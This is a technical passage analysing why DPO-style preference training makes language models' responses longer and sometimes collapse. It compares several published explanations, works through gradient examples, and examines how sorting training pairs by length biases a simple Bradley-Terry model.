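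Unlike reinforcement learning, ordinary DPO never scores new outputs during training, so a correlation between reward and length in those outputs can't influence later updates. The correlation may describe the trained model without explaining how training produced it.

### One term per token

The rival explanation is that the loss itself depends on length. To see how, call the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's the margin, $m$. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its gradient is

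$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right]$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and the rejected response. The reference model contributes nothing here because its probabilities never change. Each token of the chosen response adds a term that makes the token more probable, and each token of the rejected response adds one that makes it less probable. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight that all these terms share. It is close to zero if the margin is large and positive, so pairs that the model already separates well have little influence, and it approaches one if the model has the pair badly wrong.

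Length can affect training through the number of terms and also through the margin, which is itself a sum over tokens. Suppose a pair has responses of 300 and 100 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has given every token in both responses a log-ratio of +0.02. The long response then has an implicit reward of 0.6 and the short one 0.2. As in the bread example, the model has learned nothing about quality, but the margin is +0.4 if the long response is the chosen one and −0.4 if the short one is.

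| Log-ratio of every token | Chosen response | Margin | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | 300 tokens | +0.4 | 0.513 | 0.40 |
| +0.02 | 100 tokens | −0.4 | 0.913 | 0.60 |
| −0.02 | 300 tokens | −0.4 | 0.913 | 0.60 |
| −0.02 | 100 tokens | +0.4 | 0.513 | 0.40 |

With positive log-ratios, the pair looks easier when the longer response is the chosen one. With negative log-ratios the two cases swap.

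Neither effect exists at the first step of training, when every log-ratio is zero. The margin is then zero and the weight is 0.5 for every pair, so length matters only through the number of terms. If the long response is the chosen one, 300 terms raise probabilities and 100 lower them. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of every term, which reverses the gradient without changing its size, so the update at this step is equally large whether the chosen response is the longer or the shorter one.

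The size of the update depends on the directions of the terms as well as their number. Each term is a vector in the space of the model's parameters. If the terms all pointed the same way, those for 300 tokens would add up to three times as much as those for 100 tokens, but if their directions were unrelated, the total would be only about 1.7 times as large.

Real training should give chosen and rejected tokens different log-ratios. If $a$ is the average log-ratio per token in the chosen response and $b$ the average in the rejected one, we can split the margin into two parts:

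$$m = \beta\left[(a-b)\,\frac{T_w+T_l}{2} \;+\; \frac{a+b}{2}\,(T_w-T_l)\right]$$

The first part is how far the model separates the two responses per token, multiplied by their average length, so it is the same whichever response is longer. The second part is the length gap multiplied by the general drift, which is how far tokens in both responses have together become more or less probable. If chosen tokens have a log-ratio of +0.02 and rejected ones −0.02, there is no drift, and the margin is 0.8 whether the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, or the reverse.

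Li and colleagues observed that DPO often makes both responses less probable. Suppose the averages are now −0.01 per token for the chosen response and −0.03 for the rejected one. The separation of 0.02 per token contributes 0.4 to the margin whichever response is longer. The drift subtracts 0.4 if the chosen response is longer and adds 0.4 if it is shorter, so the margin is zero in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

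The constant log-ratio in our example is a simplification that probably exaggerates the effect of length. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) compared three instruction-tuned models with their DPO-trained versions and found that the probabilities differed most at early tokens. If the log-ratio in our example started at +0.02 and shrank by 2% with each token, it would add up to 0.87 over 100 tokens and 1.00 over 300, so the margin would be about 0.013 instead of 0.4. The paper also found that the models gave later tokens probabilities of up to 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.9 can gain at most about 0.1 in log-probability, though it can lose much more.

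### Where the direction comes from

A loss that depends on length doesn't have to favour longer responses. Imagine a dataset in which every pair has one response of 300 tokens and one of 100, and a model that can only shift the log-ratio of all tokens by the same amount, $s$. If the longer response is the chosen one in a share $p$ of the pairs, the average loss is lowest when

$$s = \frac{1}{\beta\,(300-100)}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

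The best shift is zero when $p$ is 0.5, +0.01 per token at 0.55, about +0.03 at 0.65, and −0.01 at 0.45. The sum over tokens lets the model prefer longer or shorter responses by shifting every token equally, and the labels determine which it should prefer, if either. The model in this example ends up with the same length preference as a reward model that has learned only which response is longer. Halving $\beta$ doubles the shift, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that a smaller $\beta$ goes with longer responses.

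If $s$ rises above its best value, pairs with a longer chosen response get less weight and the others get more, which pushes $s$ back down. With evenly balanced labels, this toy model does not tend to lengthen responses, so a loss with more terms for longer responses is not enough to explain lengthening. The example doesn't prove that balanced data would prevent lengthening in a real model, which can do much more than shift all its tokens together.

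How much a model writes depends on when it produces the token that ends a response, not directly on the size of the log-ratios. A chosen response of 300 tokens has 299 positions where the text continues and one where it stops. Making the continuing tokens more probable can leave less probability for stopping at those positions. If the rejected response has 100 tokens, the same update also makes the model less likely to stop at token 100, where that response ended. If the shorter response were chosen instead, the update would have the opposite effect. Averaging the log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them would change the strength of these effects but not their direction, so the labels could still make responses longer.

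### Overestimated rewards

Lu and colleagues attribute part of the increase in response length to DPO's loss. They argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, because the extra tokens inflate the margin, and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter, even if that response is better. They conclude that pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, so DPO favours long, plausible responses over short, sound ones. Their method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two responses.

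An ordinary reward model gives a response a single number regardless of its length, which is why they consider this problem unique to DPO. But the usual reinforcement learning objective also includes a penalty based on the log-ratio of the whole response, which is the same sum over tokens.

Lu and colleagues expect DPO to overestimate the reward of pairs whose chosen response is longer, and it does if the general drift is positive. In the table, a log-ratio of +0.02 gives such a pair a margin of +0.4, even though the model can't distinguish the better response from the worse one. With a log-ratio of −0.02, DPO underestimates the reward of these pairs.

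The second claim, that these pairs dominate the updates, doesn't follow from the first. In the paper's own gradient formula, a pair with a larger margin gets a smaller weight. In the example with positive log-ratios, the weight is 0.40 when the chosen response is longer and 0.60 when it is shorter. Negative log-ratios would give more weight to pairs with a longer chosen response, but then the reward for those pairs would no longer be overestimated.

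A narrower version of the claim holds if we count only the terms that raise probabilities. With positive log-ratios, a pair with a longer chosen response has 300 such terms with a weight of 0.40, which total 120. A pair with a shorter chosen response has 100 with a weight of 0.60, which total 60. Long chosen responses therefore receive more upward pressure in total. But the terms that lower probabilities total 40 in the first pair and 180 in the second, so long rejected responses receive even more downward pressure. Whether responses grow depends on how often each kind of pair occurs and how the terms combine, and the claim that rewards are overestimated doesn't determine either. Lu and colleagues also trained models on pairs separated by which response was longer, but those runs change how the labels relate to length as well as the margins.

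### Larger losses

Shao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a seemingly opposite observation. They took 1,000 random pairs and compared the DPO loss with the length gap during training. The loss was large when the chosen response was longer than the rejected one and small when it was shorter. They argue that DPO therefore prioritizes pairs with a longer chosen response, which makes the model wordy. Their remedy, D2PO, gives later tokens less weight.

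This argument is consistent with the gradient formula, since a larger loss on a pair means a smaller margin and a larger weight. But it is incompatible with the claim of overestimated rewards, because the loss always falls as the margin rises, so the same pair can't have both an unusually high margin and an unusually high loss. Lu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues agree that pairs with longer chosen responses have too much influence, but one explanation requires those pairs to have unusually high margins and the other requires unusually low ones.

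The measurement alone doesn't show that length causes the larger loss. Pairs with longer chosen responses may differ in other ways. For example, the two responses may be closer in quality and therefore harder to tell apart. A larger weight also doesn't necessarily make responses longer without limit. In the toy model, a negative drift gives these pairs more weight, which pushes the drift back towards its best value.

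### Small probabilities

Liu and colleagues start from the probability of a whole response. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that the sizes of the two derivatives have the ratio

$$\frac{|\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)|}{|\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)|} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

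A longer response usually has a much smaller probability, so the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that probability is much larger in magnitude. According to the paper that introduced LD-DPO, this means that DPO mainly makes the chosen response more probable if it is the longer one. If the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly suppresses it, which doesn't guarantee that the short chosen response becomes more probable. This biases the model towards longer responses. LD-DPO reduces the contribution of the tokens in the longer response that go beyond the length of the shorter one.

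The formula is correct, but training adjusts the model's parameters rather than the probabilities of responses directly. A change in a parameter moves a small probability by a correspondingly small amount, since $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Multiplying by this cancels the probability in the derivative and leaves both responses with the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. If every token had a probability of one half, the ratio in the formula would be $2^{200}$ for responses of 300 and 100 tokens. If parameter updates differed by that much, DPO would in effect ignore the shorter response in every such pair. After the cancellation, length can matter only through the number of per-token terms and the margin.

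Their measurements have a similar limitation. For two models in training, they subtracted the log-probability of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. When they counted only as many tokens from each response as the shorter one had, the average difference rose by 18 to 20 for pairs with a longer chosen response and fell by about 14 for pairs with a longer rejected one. This confirms that extra tokens strongly affect raw log-probabilities, but most of that effect may also be present in the reference model, in which case DPO subtracts it.

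Liu and colleagues also report that when the chosen response is longer, its log-probability minus the rejected response's is negative and keeps decreasing. If they mean that the difference decreases during training, this would be evidence of a falling margin, because the reference model's part of the margin is fixed, and it would agree with Shao and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues plotted the difference against the length gap, so the decrease may show only that a response with more tokens has a lower probability.

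### Whether the sign of the log-ratio settles the conflict

Lu and colleagues expect high margins where Shao and colleagues found high losses. Both could be right about the margins if training made the tokens in both responses more probable on average in one set of runs and less probable in the other. The direction of this change could also vary during a single run, or between models and datasets.

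Negative log-ratios seem more likely in ordinary DPO because both responses often lose probability, and negative log-ratios would produce the pattern that Shao and colleagues measured. This evidence is indirect, since none of the three accounts is based on a direct measurement of the average log-ratio per token, separated by which response is longer. Even if such a measurement reconciled the margins, it wouldn't fix the arguments about influence. The claim that overestimated rewards dominate would still conflict with the weight in the gradient, and the argument from small probabilities would still omit the step from probabilities to parameters.

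Park and colleagues' responses nearly doubled in length within a tenth of an epoch. Differences in weight between pairs depend on the margin and start at zero, while the labels and the number of terms affect the very first update. The early growth therefore fits explanations based on the labels and the number of terms more naturally than those based on the margin, although a tenth of an epoch can be long enough for margins to change.

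### Is DPO already length-normalised?

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability makes DPO less sensitive to length than a method that compares raw log-probabilities. It removes the length effect present at the start of training, because every log-ratio begins at zero. But DPO sums the log-ratio over tokens instead of averaging it, so any later change that affects many tokens still adds up to more in a longer response.

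*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a response's token length from its feedback length, which is the number of parts that the method compares separately. It argues that DPO implicitly sets the feedback length to one, whether a response has 100 tokens or 300, because DPO compares two complete responses, much as a rater does. The loss therefore adds up the log-ratios first and applies $-\log\sigma$ once to the total.

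Their own method, ADPO, divides each response into parts and applies the function to every pair of corresponding parts before adding up the results:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}-\log\sigma\big(\beta S_w(i)-\beta S_l(i)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the feedback length, and $S_w(i)$ and $S_l(i)$ are the summed log-ratios of the $i$-th part of the chosen and rejected responses. When $M=1$, this is ordinary DPO. One version splits both responses into the same number of parts, and another uses parts with a fixed number of tokens and pads the shorter response.

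This reading doesn't contradict the derivation above, because a feedback length of one means only that there is a single comparison, which can include any number of log-ratios. Dividing the responses into more parts wouldn't necessarily remove the effect of token length. If we divide the responses of 300 and 100 tokens into 100 parts each, every comparison is between three tokens and one. With a log-ratio of +0.02 per token, each margin is only 0.004 and each weight is close to 0.5, so the weights hardly depend on which response is longer. But the longer response still contributes 300 terms to the gradient, compared with 100 from the shorter one.

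Finer comparisons may still be useful. Oi and colleagues found that using 128 parts raised a Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.3% under DPO to 45.8%, and its ordinary win rate from 37.9% to 41.1%. These gains indicate better responses by the judge's standard, but they don't isolate the effect of token length on training.

### How to separate the data from the loss

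The most informative experiment would train ordinary DPO on pairs in which the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter, with the same length gaps and quality differences in both directions. If the labels cause the lengthening, most of it should disappear. If responses still grew, the cause would have to be the loss or some other part of training. When Singhal and colleagues balanced reward-model data by length, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed on one of their datasets, so equal counts may leave other cues to length in place.

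Training on pairs of equal length would be a slightly different test, because with no length gap the drift term drops out of the margin and both responses contribute the same number of tokens. If the model still wrote much longer responses, the cause could not be labels that favor longer responses or sums over unequal numbers of tokens. It would then be more plausible that, as Park and colleagues suggest, DPO goes wrong on outputs unlike its training data.

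One could also keep the original data and replace the sum over tokens in the loss with an average. If responses still grew longer, that would point to the labels. An end to the growth would be harder to interpret, because averaging makes the margins much smaller as well as less dependent on length, and the model may learn less about length only because it learns less overall. A fair comparison would have to adjust $\beta$ so that the two losses change the model by similar amounts.

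The labels need checking too. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four, including UltraFeedback, its scores matched the labels on only 70% to 80% of the pairs. If the mismatches were mostly pairs where the chosen response was longer, that would suggest the labels favour length, provided the reward model had no length bias itself.

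The easiest check is to record the average log-ratio per token during training, separately for chosen and rejected responses and for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. DPO already calculates the necessary numbers. If the drift were positive in runs like those of Lu and colleagues and negative in runs like those of Shao and colleagues, that would reconcile their margins. If it had the same sign in both, at least one of the margins would need a different explanation.

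## Collapse when pairs are selected or labelled by length

If DPO responds differently depending on whether the chosen response is the longer or the shorter of the pair, training on only one kind of pair should exaggerate the difference. Lu and colleagues tried this, and one of their models lost most of its ability to follow instructions. The phrase "sorted by length" could describe their training data, but it has three meanings, and results about one don't carry over to the others.

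Splitting by length means dividing preference pairs into subsets according to whether the chosen or the rejected response is longer, while keeping the raters' labels. Labelling by length means marking the shorter response, or the longer one, as chosen regardless of quality. Ordering by length changes only when the model trains on each pair. In the stale bread example, the rater chose the 26-word answer over the 7-word one. Splitting would put this pair in the subset with longer chosen responses. Labelling the shorter response as better would make "Because it dries out in the air" the chosen response. Ordering would only move the pair to an earlier or later batch.

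Splitting or labelling pairs by length makes length a perfect shortcut, because a rule that only counts tokens then gets every training label right. In the helpfulness datasets described earlier, length was only a weak clue to the label. After splitting, the chosen response is still the one that raters judged better, whereas labels based on length carry no direct information about quality.

### Signs of collapse

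The simplest check is to run the same benchmarks before and after training. A large drop means the model has lost some ability, but multiple-choice benchmarks can fail to show that a model no longer writes well.

Response lengths can reveal a breakdown that win rates don't show. Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data and capped its responses at 256 tokens. After DPO, the responses averaged 250 tokens, so most must have reached the limit or come close to it. After SimPO, a method that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model, they averaged under 15 tokens. In one example, the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred response was "I'll give you the links." Yet GPT-4 preferred both models' responses to the starting model's, 74% of the time for DPO and 79% for SimPO.

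A third sign is that one token, or a few forms of one word, dominates the output. Counting repeated phrases catches the obvious cases but misses others. Li and colleagues found no degenerate samples from Gemma-2-9B this way, although 11 of the 12 samples they had saved cycled through forms of the word "crash". Some other models broke down only after finishing a normal answer. The researchers therefore also measured collapse without sampling text. They ran the trained model over existing rejected responses and checked which tokens had gained the probability that training took away from the starting model's predictions. If one token gained most of it, they counted the run as collapsed.

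The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses may also fall together, as they often do under DPO. Li and colleagues credit Yuan and colleagues with proving that losses based on the difference between these log-probabilities couple the gradients of the two responses. This makes sense because responses to the same prompt often share words and phrases, so an update that makes one less probable can also make the other less probable.

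When chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, that is a warning sign of collapse but not proof of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the log-probability of rejected responses fell by more than 30 per token, yet the model's writing stayed almost as fluent as before. Gemma-2-9B collapsed even though its chosen responses became slightly more probable. The outcome depends largely on which tokens gain the lost probability. In Llama-3.2-3B it went to ordinary tokens, while in most of the collapsed models it went to a token to which the starting model had assigned a very low probability.

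### Training on one kind of pair

Lu and colleagues selected two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs. In the "long" subset the chosen response is always longer than the rejected one, and in the "short" subset it is always shorter. The model was Tulu2-13B-SFT, which has 13 billion parameters and had already been fine-tuned on example responses. They trained it on each subset and on the full set, once with DPO and once with SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. The table gives the scores in percent.

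| Benchmark | Before training | DPO, long | DPO, short | DPO, all | SamPO, long | SamPO, short | SamPO, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 40.6 | 41.2 | 34.5 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 41.7 | 42.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 37.2 | 37.9 | 6.0 | 43.8 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 44.1 |
| PiQA (physical common sense) | 81.4 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 81.8 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 81.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.5 | 55.9 | 54.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 55.8 |
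| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 33.8 | 38.7 | 30.5 | 35.9 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 40.2 |
| Average | 49.7 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 52.8 |

DPO on the "short" subset lowered the average by 9 points, and about two thirds of that drop came from IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely changed, so the model seems to have kept its knowledge and lost much of its ability to write what a prompt asks for. It still solved a third of the maths problems, so it wasn't repeating one token in every response. The benchmark scores don't otherwise show how it failed. It may have stopped too early or written long but incoherent text.

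With SamPO, the average on the "short" subset was 49.7 instead of 40.6. Lu and colleagues report a 9.2% improvement, but this is the difference in percentage points (9.1 when calculated from the published averages). The relative improvement is more than 22%. SamPO therefore kept the average at its level before training but did not raise it, and the IFEval score still fell by about 3 points.

The comparison between the two losses is the strongest part of the experiment because both runs used the same pairs and labels, and only the loss changed. The "short" and "long" subsets contain different prompts and responses, so a difference in their results could have causes other than length.

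The results for the "long" subset are less informative. Lu and colleagues argue that overestimated rewards made the model trained on this subset worse than the one trained on the full set. But the full set has more than twice as many pairs, which could explain a gap of 1 point. If overestimated rewards were the problem, SamPO should also have helped on the "long" subset, but its average there was slightly lower than DPO's. Differences this small may also be due to chance. In another of their comparisons, DPO on the same model and dataset averaged 52.8, almost a point above the 52.0 in the table.

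### Why shorter chosen responses may be worse

Lu and colleagues say that DPO collapsed on the "short" subset because it underestimated the reward, but this doesn't explain why the model would stop following instructions. A possible explanation comes from the earlier toy model, which can only shift every token's log-ratio by the same amount. If the chosen response is sometimes shorter and sometimes longer, the average loss is lowest at some finite shift. If it is always shorter, lowering every token's log-probability further always reduces the loss.

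Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 300 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Lowering the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1 gives a margin of 2 and reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.13. But it also makes the chosen response about 22,000 times less probable. When the length gap is smaller, the log-probabilities have to fall further to reduce the loss by the same amount. With a gap of 20 tokens, they have to fall by 1 per token.

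On the "long" subset, by contrast, raising every token's log-probability reduces the loss. This is safer because a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. Raising it also moves the model towards text in the dataset, while lowering it moves the model away from that text without specifying what to write instead. In the full set, pairs with longer chosen responses counteract the fall in log-probabilities because it increases their loss.

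This account fits the pattern in the table. Only the "short" subset led to collapse, and only when the loss summed over unequal numbers of tokens. In SamPO, an equal shift of all tokens cancels out. The account is still an inference from a very simple model. Recording the log-probability of the chosen responses during DPO on the "short" subset could test it. If those responses didn't become much less probable, the account would be wrong.

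### Always preferring the shorter answer

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, labelled pairs by length and saw no comparable collapse. They used two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-1.5B-Distill and DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They sampled two responses from each model for every question in the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of harder maths problems. They then marked the shorter response as chosen, whether or not it was correct, and trained with SimPO.

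The average response on the test questions became roughly 30% to 60% shorter. Accuracy fluctuated during training, but the researchers describe it as staying within an acceptable range without significant degradation. Because this is a judgment rather than a measured margin, the experiment is stronger evidence that the models avoided a breakdown than that shorter responses did not reduce accuracy.

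Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, while correct answers became only 10% to 25% shorter. For both models, wrong answers on MATH had averaged more than 6,000 tokens before training, and correct ones fewer than 3,000.

### Why this run did not collapse

Poor labels can't be the main reason for the collapse on the "short" subset. Raters had judged the chosen responses there to be better, while Su and colleagues ignored correctness altogether and their models did not collapse. The two experiments were not designed as a comparison and differ in several other ways, so we can only judge which differences are plausible explanations.

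The loss is the most obvious candidate. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so making every token less probable by the same amount doesn't change the difference between the two scores. The downward drift that may have damaged the model in Lu and colleagues' experiment would therefore not lower this loss. SamPO also removes the incentive for this drift, and it prevented the collapse on the same data.

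Preferring short answers was also a reasonable rule for these maths problems. Su and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question before training and found that the shortest was correct for more than 60% of the questions in every combination of model and dataset, and for more than 80% with DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview. With DeepSeek-1.5B-Distill on GSM8K, however, the fourth shortest answer was the most accurate. A rule that usually favours correct answers can still be useful even though nobody checks them.

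The researchers cut off training samples at 8,000 tokens, which probably helped too. A response that reaches this limit before giving an answer is both long and useless, so preferring the shorter response often means preferring one that finishes. Both responses in a pair also came from the model being trained, and learning to favour one of its own typical answers over another may require smaller changes to the model than learning from text in a fixed dataset.

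Su and colleagues' tests may also have missed some damage, because they covered maths, whereas Lu and colleagues found the largest drop in instruction following. Lu and colleagues' GSM8K score fell from 40.6% to 34.5%, a serious but much smaller drop. Training with SimPO on the "short" subset and with DPO on Su and colleagues' pairs, then testing both models on the same benchmarks, would separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

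### Early stopping as a shortcut

In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over tokens creates its own shortcut. They base this on the conjecture that, for some coherent responses, the average log-probability per token rises with length. Their measurements on UltraFeedback show this trend for two base models. A likely reason is that later tokens have more context and are easier to predict.

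A length-normalised loss falls when the average log-probability of the rejected response falls. Suppose a rejected response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, but its first 50 tokens average −1.2. Ending the response after 50 tokens would lower its average and reduce the loss, even though the model had learned nothing about why the response was bad. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model can reduce the loss by cutting off poor responses.

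Training on a fixed dataset can make the model more likely to stop at a given point, which leaves less probability for the tokens that continue the rejected response, even though the response itself stays the same length. If the chance of stopping at each position rises from almost zero to 10%, every continuing token loses about 0.1 in log-probability. The chosen response loses probability in the same way until it ends, so this should reduce the training loss most reliably when the chosen response is the shorter one. If a later round trains on the model's own responses, truncated responses can enter the data directly.

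To counter the shortcut, Gupta and colleagues penalise the model for ending a response before it is as long as the longest response to the same prompt. A stronger penalty led to longer responses, and a moderate one gave the best overall results on AlpacaEval 2. The longer responses are consistent with the original loss having made the model stop too early, but they don't show that it did, because a penalty on stopping would probably lengthen any model's responses.

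Lu and colleagues' results with SimPO, which averages over tokens, are mixed. The Pythia model's responses of under 15 tokens look like early stopping. But when they trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on UltraFeedback with SimPO, its responses grew from 262 to 336 tokens.

Early stopping is also not enough to explain the collapse on the "short" subset. Gupta and colleagues' argument applies to losses that average over tokens and have no reference model, whereas DPO sums over tokens and uses a reference model. The pairs in the "short" subset could still teach a model to stop early, because the chosen response always ends first, but SamPO trained on the same pairs and caused no collapse.

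### A shared shift in the hidden states

Averaging the loss over tokens doesn't prevent every kind of collapse. Li and colleagues used such a loss to train models to rank driving responses, and 14 of 17 base models broke down even though they ranked unseen responses well. They traced the failure to a change that has little effect on the loss.

Before a language model predicts a token, it computes a vector called the final hidden state. Its output layer turns this vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. Li and colleagues compared the hidden states before and after training and split the change at each position $t$ into two parts:

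$$h_t^{\text{trained}} - h_t^{\text{start}} = \bar b + r_t$$

Here $\bar b$, the common-mode offset, is the average change over all positions, and $r_t$ is what remains at position $t$. The offset was almost the same across prompts and very similar for chosen and rejected responses.

The offset affects both responses alike, so it hardly changes the difference between their scores. Adding the offsets from four collapsed models to the corresponding starting models lowered the log-probability per token by 15 to 65 in both responses, but changed the difference between the two by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average. The loss therefore does little to stop the offset from growing during training.

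The damage appears once the offset raises one token's score above that of the token the starting model preferred. If the preferred token leads by 20, raising the other token by 15 relative to it doesn't change the prediction, but raising it by 25 does. When the same token takes the lead at most positions, the model writes it over and over. In seven of nine closely tracked models, the token went from leading at fewer than 10% of positions to leading at a majority within 100 steps. A collapse can thus look sudden even if the offset has grown gradually.

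Two experiments provide good evidence that the offset causes this collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model made the same token dominate the output on every test prompt, while random vectors of the same size did not. In a collapsed model, subtracting half of the offset's effect on the token scores reduced the share of degenerate responses to 60 prompts from 100% to zero.

The size of the offset's effect depends on how long the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart. Li and colleagues measure this by the difference in log-probability per token at which the gradient has almost vanished, which they call the loss's demand. The demand is about $5/\beta$ for a loss that averages over tokens, and about $5/\beta$ divided by the response length for DPO. The next table compares runs of Llama-2-7B on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. The last column shows how often a public reward model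 rated the trained model's responses above the starting model's.

| Loss | Amount of training | Demand per token | Degenerate responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per token, $\beta=0.12$ | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

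Adding a reference model made no difference, so that isn't what protects DPO from collapse. Li and colleagues attribute the protection to the small difference DPO requires per token. Its loss sums over the whole response, so small differences add up to a large margin. Lu and colleagues mention that SimPO collapsed with $\beta=0.1$ and three epochs of training, so they used $\beta=2.5$ instead. This fits the same explanation, because a $\beta$ of 0.1 requires a difference of at least 50 per token.

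In the SimPO run with less training, few responses were repetitive, but many were strings of unrelated words, and the reward model scored the starting model's responses higher more than 90% of the time. Ranking accuracy would not have revealed this problem. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to write responses that two reward models scored lower, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.79.

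Most of these runs began from base models that had not been fine-tuned on example responses. When the researchers applied SimPO with its official settings to a model fine-tuned this way, no single token came to dominate its output, even with three times the training. The longer training still made its responses worse. The reward model scored them higher than the starting model's 63% of the time after the shorter run and 34% after the longer one.

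None of this shows that length causes the offset. Li and colleagues varied the loss, the starting model and the amount of training, and ordinary DPO never led to collapse in their experiments. It might do so on the "short" subset, where lowering the probability of both responses reduces DPO's loss instead of leaving it almost unchanged. Researchers could check whether DPO on that subset produces the same kind of shift, since calculating the offset requires only the model before and after training.

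## Presenting training examples in order of length

Sorting training examples by length does not change any pair or label, so any harm must come from the order of the updates or from which examples share a batch. Developers often sort data this way for reasons unrelated to preferences.

### Padding, curricula and kinds of sorting

The usual reason is speed. A processor handles a batch as a rectangular block, so a training script fills up the shorter examples with padding, meaning dummy tokens that cost computation and carry no information. A batch with responses of 100, 120, 130 and 1,000 tokens becomes a block of 4,000 positions, about two thirds of them padding. Putting examples of similar length together avoids most of this waste. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training*, measured 32.5% padding in randomly mixed batches from a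 dataset of conversations about images. Sorting by length made training on it 1.42 times as fast. (This is a different team from the one that trained models to rank driving responses.)

The other reason for ordering examples by length is curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. Older curricula in language processing often used sentence length as an easily computed measure of difficulty.

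Examples can be ordered by length in several ways. With a global sort, training goes through the whole dataset once, from the shortest examples to the longest or the reverse. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.length_grouped_sampler* sorts the examples, cuts the list into batches and shuffles the batches in every epoch, so each batch holds examples of similar length but the batches come in random order. Hugging Face's version shuffles the examples first, cuts them into large chunks and sorts within each chunk, so training goes through the range of lengths many times per epoch.

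Preference pairs can be sorted by several different lengths. Sorting by total length puts pairs of two short responses first. Sorting by length gap (chosen minus rejected), from most negative to most positive, puts every pair with a shorter chosen response before every pair with a longer one. Sorting by the length of the chosen response alone has a similar effect. If the lengths of the two responses were independent and evenly spread over the same range, the chosen response would be the shorter one in 95% of the first tenth of the pairs and 5% of the last tenth. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so the real imbalance would be smaller.

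### A bias from balanced data

Take a Bradley-Terry model whose only feature is which response is longer. It gives the longer response a score of $w$ and the shorter one a score of zero, so it predicts that a rater will choose the longer response with probability $\sigma(w)$. In 50 training pairs the longer response is the chosen one, and in 50 the shorter. The best weight for these data is zero. Training starts there, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one pair per update:

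$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,\sigma(-w)\ \ \text{(longer chosen)}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,\sigma(w)\ \ \text{(shorter chosen)}$$

If the pairs come in random order, $w$ fluctuates slightly and typically ends about 0.1 above or below zero. If the 50 pairs with a shorter chosen response come first, $w$ falls to about −1.5. By then the model gives the shorter response a high probability of being chosen, so another such pair would lower $w$ by only 0.018, while the first pair with a longer chosen response raises it by 0.082. The second block therefore raises $w$ by more than the first lowered it, and $w$ ends near +1.0. The model now gives the longer response a 73% chance of being chosen, although neither length was chosen more often in the data.

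| Order of the pairs | Final weight | Predicted chance that the longer response is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | within about 0.1 of zero | 48% to 52% |
| Shorter chosen first | +1.0 | 73% |
| Longer chosen first | −1.0 | 27% |
| Shorter chosen first, learning rate falling steadily to zero | −0.4 | 40% |
| Shorter chosen first, repeated for many epochs | +1.1 | 76% |
| Shorter chosen first, then one shuffled epoch | +0.1 on average | 52% |

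Learning-rate decay can reverse the bias. If the rate falls linearly from 0.1 to zero, the first block gets about three quarters of the total step size, and the second block can't undo the first block's effect. Knowing only that a dataset was sorted is therefore not enough to predict which end will have more influence.

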